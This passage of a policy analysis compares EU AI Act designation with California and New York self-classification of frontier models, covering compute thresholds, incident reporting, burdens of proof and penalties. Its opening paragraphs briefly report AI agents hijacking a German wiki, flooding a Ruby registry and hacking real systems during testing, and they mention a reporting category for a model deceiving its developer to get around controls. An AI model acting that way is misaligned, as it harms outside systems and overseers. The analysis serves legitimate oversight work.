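LawAI suggests a simpler argument based on Sol. The Act requires reports of serious incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly". If Sol was on the market and helped cause the incident, OpenAI had to report the incident, and a useful report had to include the prototype. Under this reasoning, the AI Office would receive information about the prototype, but the prototype would not itself become a covered model, so OpenAI would still have no duty under the Act to evaluate or secure it. The reasoning also fails if every model involved is unreleased.

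OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, it later reported another incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, but nobody has explained which obligation that report fell under. A report to the Office therefore doesn't prove that the developer considers every model involved to be covered. LawAI also notes that OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a Ruby software registry with hundreds of packages.

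Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during testing before deployment. If those companies planned to release the models in the EU, it is easier to decide whether the models are covered, because the Commission expects a provider to assess risks from the start of the large pre-training run. The legal gap is widest for models that a company does not plan to release.

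California's law had no market condition, but it did not lead to a compulsory report either. SB 53 requires incident reports only about frontier models, and LawAI notes that public information does not show whether the prototype was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The incident also had to meet the statutory definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four categories require actual harm, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt most that the incident met this last condition, and California concluded that the incident was not reportable. New York uses the same definition. The EU's rules arguably did require a report, even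 though they cover internal models less widely than the states' laws do.

### The disputes side by side

| Dispute | Law | Who acts first | Who must prove what | Duties meanwhile | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent developer | EU | AI Office, by requesting information | Commission: compute above 10^25. Provider: any rebuttal | Full, if above 10^25 | Designation and probably a fine; EU courts |
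| | California, New York | Attorney general; in New York, possibly DIGIT | State: every element of coverage | Full, if above 10^26, but the developer ignores them | Settlement or judgment |
| Two counts | EU | Provider, by notifying or staying silent | Commission: that its method fits the Act | Full, on the Commission's count | Commission decision; EU courts |
| | California, New York | Developer, by choosing a count | State: that the law includes the disputed compute | None, on the developer's count | Court ruling; in New York, perhaps a rule |
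| Capable but below | EU | Commission | Commission: capabilities or impact equal to the most advanced | Basic duties only | Designation or no action |
| | California, New York | Nobody | Nothing to prove | None | New legislation |
| Above but behind | EU | Provider, by notifying with a rebuttal | Provider: no systemic risk | Full | Acceptance or rejection; EU courts |
| | California, New York | Developer, by complying | Nothing: capability is irrelevant | Full | No dispute |
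| Never released | EU | AI Office, if it learns of the model | Commission: that internal use counts as placing on the market | Disputed | Case-by-case decision |
| | California, New York | Developer, by classifying itself | State: compute and revenue; in New York, also a link to the state | Full, except for reports due on release | Settlement or judgment, if the state finds out |

### Arguments over designation

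The best argument for designation is that it can reach a capable model that a compute threshold misses. The Commission has not announced any such designation, but the power still affects developers it never designates, because a company that keeps a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the duties cannot be sure that this will work.

A designation can also come before anyone has been harmed, since it depends on what a model can do. An attorney general can also investigate before any harm, but has little reason to single out a company that has drawn no attention and had no accident. The independent testing that California's November recommendations call for would begin during training, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The testing would check safety rather than coverage, but a tester present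 during training might notice that a model is about to cross a threshold.

Critics of designation can point to the AI Office's small staff. The usual answer is that the presumption classifies most models without any decision by the Office, which only has to deal with the disputed ones. This is a good answer for models above 10^25 FLOP, but the Office has to do nearly all the work of classifying capable models below that threshold, and those are the models that justify the designation power.

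Slow decisions and long lawsuits do less harm when a model is above the threshold, because the provider must keep meeting its duties in the meantime and so bears the burden of the delay. Delay favours the provider when a model is below the threshold, since it has no extra duties while the Commission gathers evidence.

The complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to answer. A provider cannot calculate whether its model is equivalent to "the most advanced", and even Lagodinsky, who helped negotiate the Act, wants clearer limits. The defence is that a fixed numerical threshold is predictable but goes out of date, as Bertuzzi noted of the EU's own. Some uncertainty is unavoidable if the law is to follow capability, but the Commission could reduce it by publishing anonymised summaries of its decisions on rebuttals.

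Political pressure could distort designation, because a regulator may avoid naming a company with powerful political allies. In August 2025, President Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory towards American technology companies. Most of the companies above the EU threshold are American.

A government may also use a designation to punish a company. In March 2026, the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to a commentary published by LawAI, a federal judge in California concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, while an appeals court in Washington upheld the company's exclusion under a separate law. The commentary warns that the open-ended definition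 of a supply chain risk lets officials coerce companies by threatening to apply the label.

The label had nothing to do with training compute. The AI Act gives a provider more protection, since the Commission must apply the Annex XIII criteria and give reasons that a court can review. But the criteria have no weights, so the Commission could still act on an unstated motive. Self-classification is also open to political influence, because the attorneys general of California and New York are elected and choose whom to investigate.

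### Arguments over self-classification

Self-classification takes little work because the developer already has the records and the state needs no staff to classify models. It also suits a legislature that wants to learn before it regulates further. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed, and see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence in the meantime. This argument is weaker when applied to coverage, because a company that wrongly leaves itself out supplies no evidence.

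Supporters can also say that 10^26 is a clear line. Judged by the aims listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the threshold is good at giving developers an early and simple answer, except in close cases, but outsiders cannot easily verify that answer.

A developer in California can release a model without waiting for an official to classify it. So can a provider in the EU, which must notify the Commission but does not need its approval, so avoiding the wait is a smaller advantage of self-classification than it sounds. The difference is that the EU provider must comply with the duties while it disputes them.

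The main objection to self-classification is that a covered company that fails to report itself is hard to detect. Detection is probably easier among the largest companies today, because few companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations and most of those want publicity for their models. It will get harder as computing becomes cheaper and more companies reach the threshold, and it is already hard when a firm keeps its model to itself. Requiring any company near the threshold to file its compute figure would answer most of the objection and still let the company decide whether it is covered.

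The state also learns of errors late, and its penalties may be too small to make up for the delay. Suppose compliance would cost the Austin company $3 million a year. If it stays silent for a year in which it owed seven documents, it risks at most $7 million in California, counting one violation per document. On money alone, silence is cheaper unless the company puts its chance of being caught and losing above 43%. Adding New York's maximum of $22 million lowers that threshold to about 10%. In the EU, where the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $90 million for this company, the threshold is 3.3%.

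These calculations assume the maximum penalty and leave out bad publicity, which may worry a large company more than the fine. A state can also sue under other laws once a model has caused harm, as California has done with OpenAI. LawAI nonetheless wants California to have investigative powers designed for AI incidents, including the power to compel records and testimony, and to require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. Those changes would help the state after an incident but would not help it identify companies that had misclassified themselves before then.

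### Whether an EU notification makes coverage harder to deny

A provider notifies the Commission when it expects a model to exceed 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the states' threshold. For most models, the notification does not affect the company's position in California or New York. A company that reported 4 × 10^25 FLOP could even show its notification to an attorney general as evidence that the state law does not cover it.

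The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. Provided that the estimate is sound and the states count the same operations, a model with a reported figure below 7.7 × 10^25 is under the states' threshold of 10^26, and one with a reported figure above 1.43 × 10^26 is over it. Between those figures, the notification alone would not show whether the model is over the threshold.

The compute figure a provider gives the EU would still be good evidence. A provider at ten times the EU threshold gains almost nothing in Europe by understating its compute by a few per cent, so it has less reason to do so there than when answering a state.

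The notification could also help a state prove two other elements of coverage. A provider that has told the Commission it has a general-purpose AI model would have trouble arguing in court that the same model was not "designed for generality of output". The notification would also be strong evidence of how much compute the company intended to use, since it is usually due before training starts. Intended compute can determine whether a state law covers a model that is still being trained.

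A company can still deny coverage, because the laws have different definitions and a filing under one does not bind the company under another. The state also has to get the document, most likely from the company. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to sign a confidentiality agreement with the Commission so that they can share information, but a federal agreement would not automatically give a state access.

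A company's defence in a state can also count against it in the EU. If the Austin company produces its logs and proves to California's Attorney General that it used only 9 × 10^25 operations, it wins the dispute over SB 53. But it also proves that it used nine times the EU threshold for a model it never reported to the Commission.
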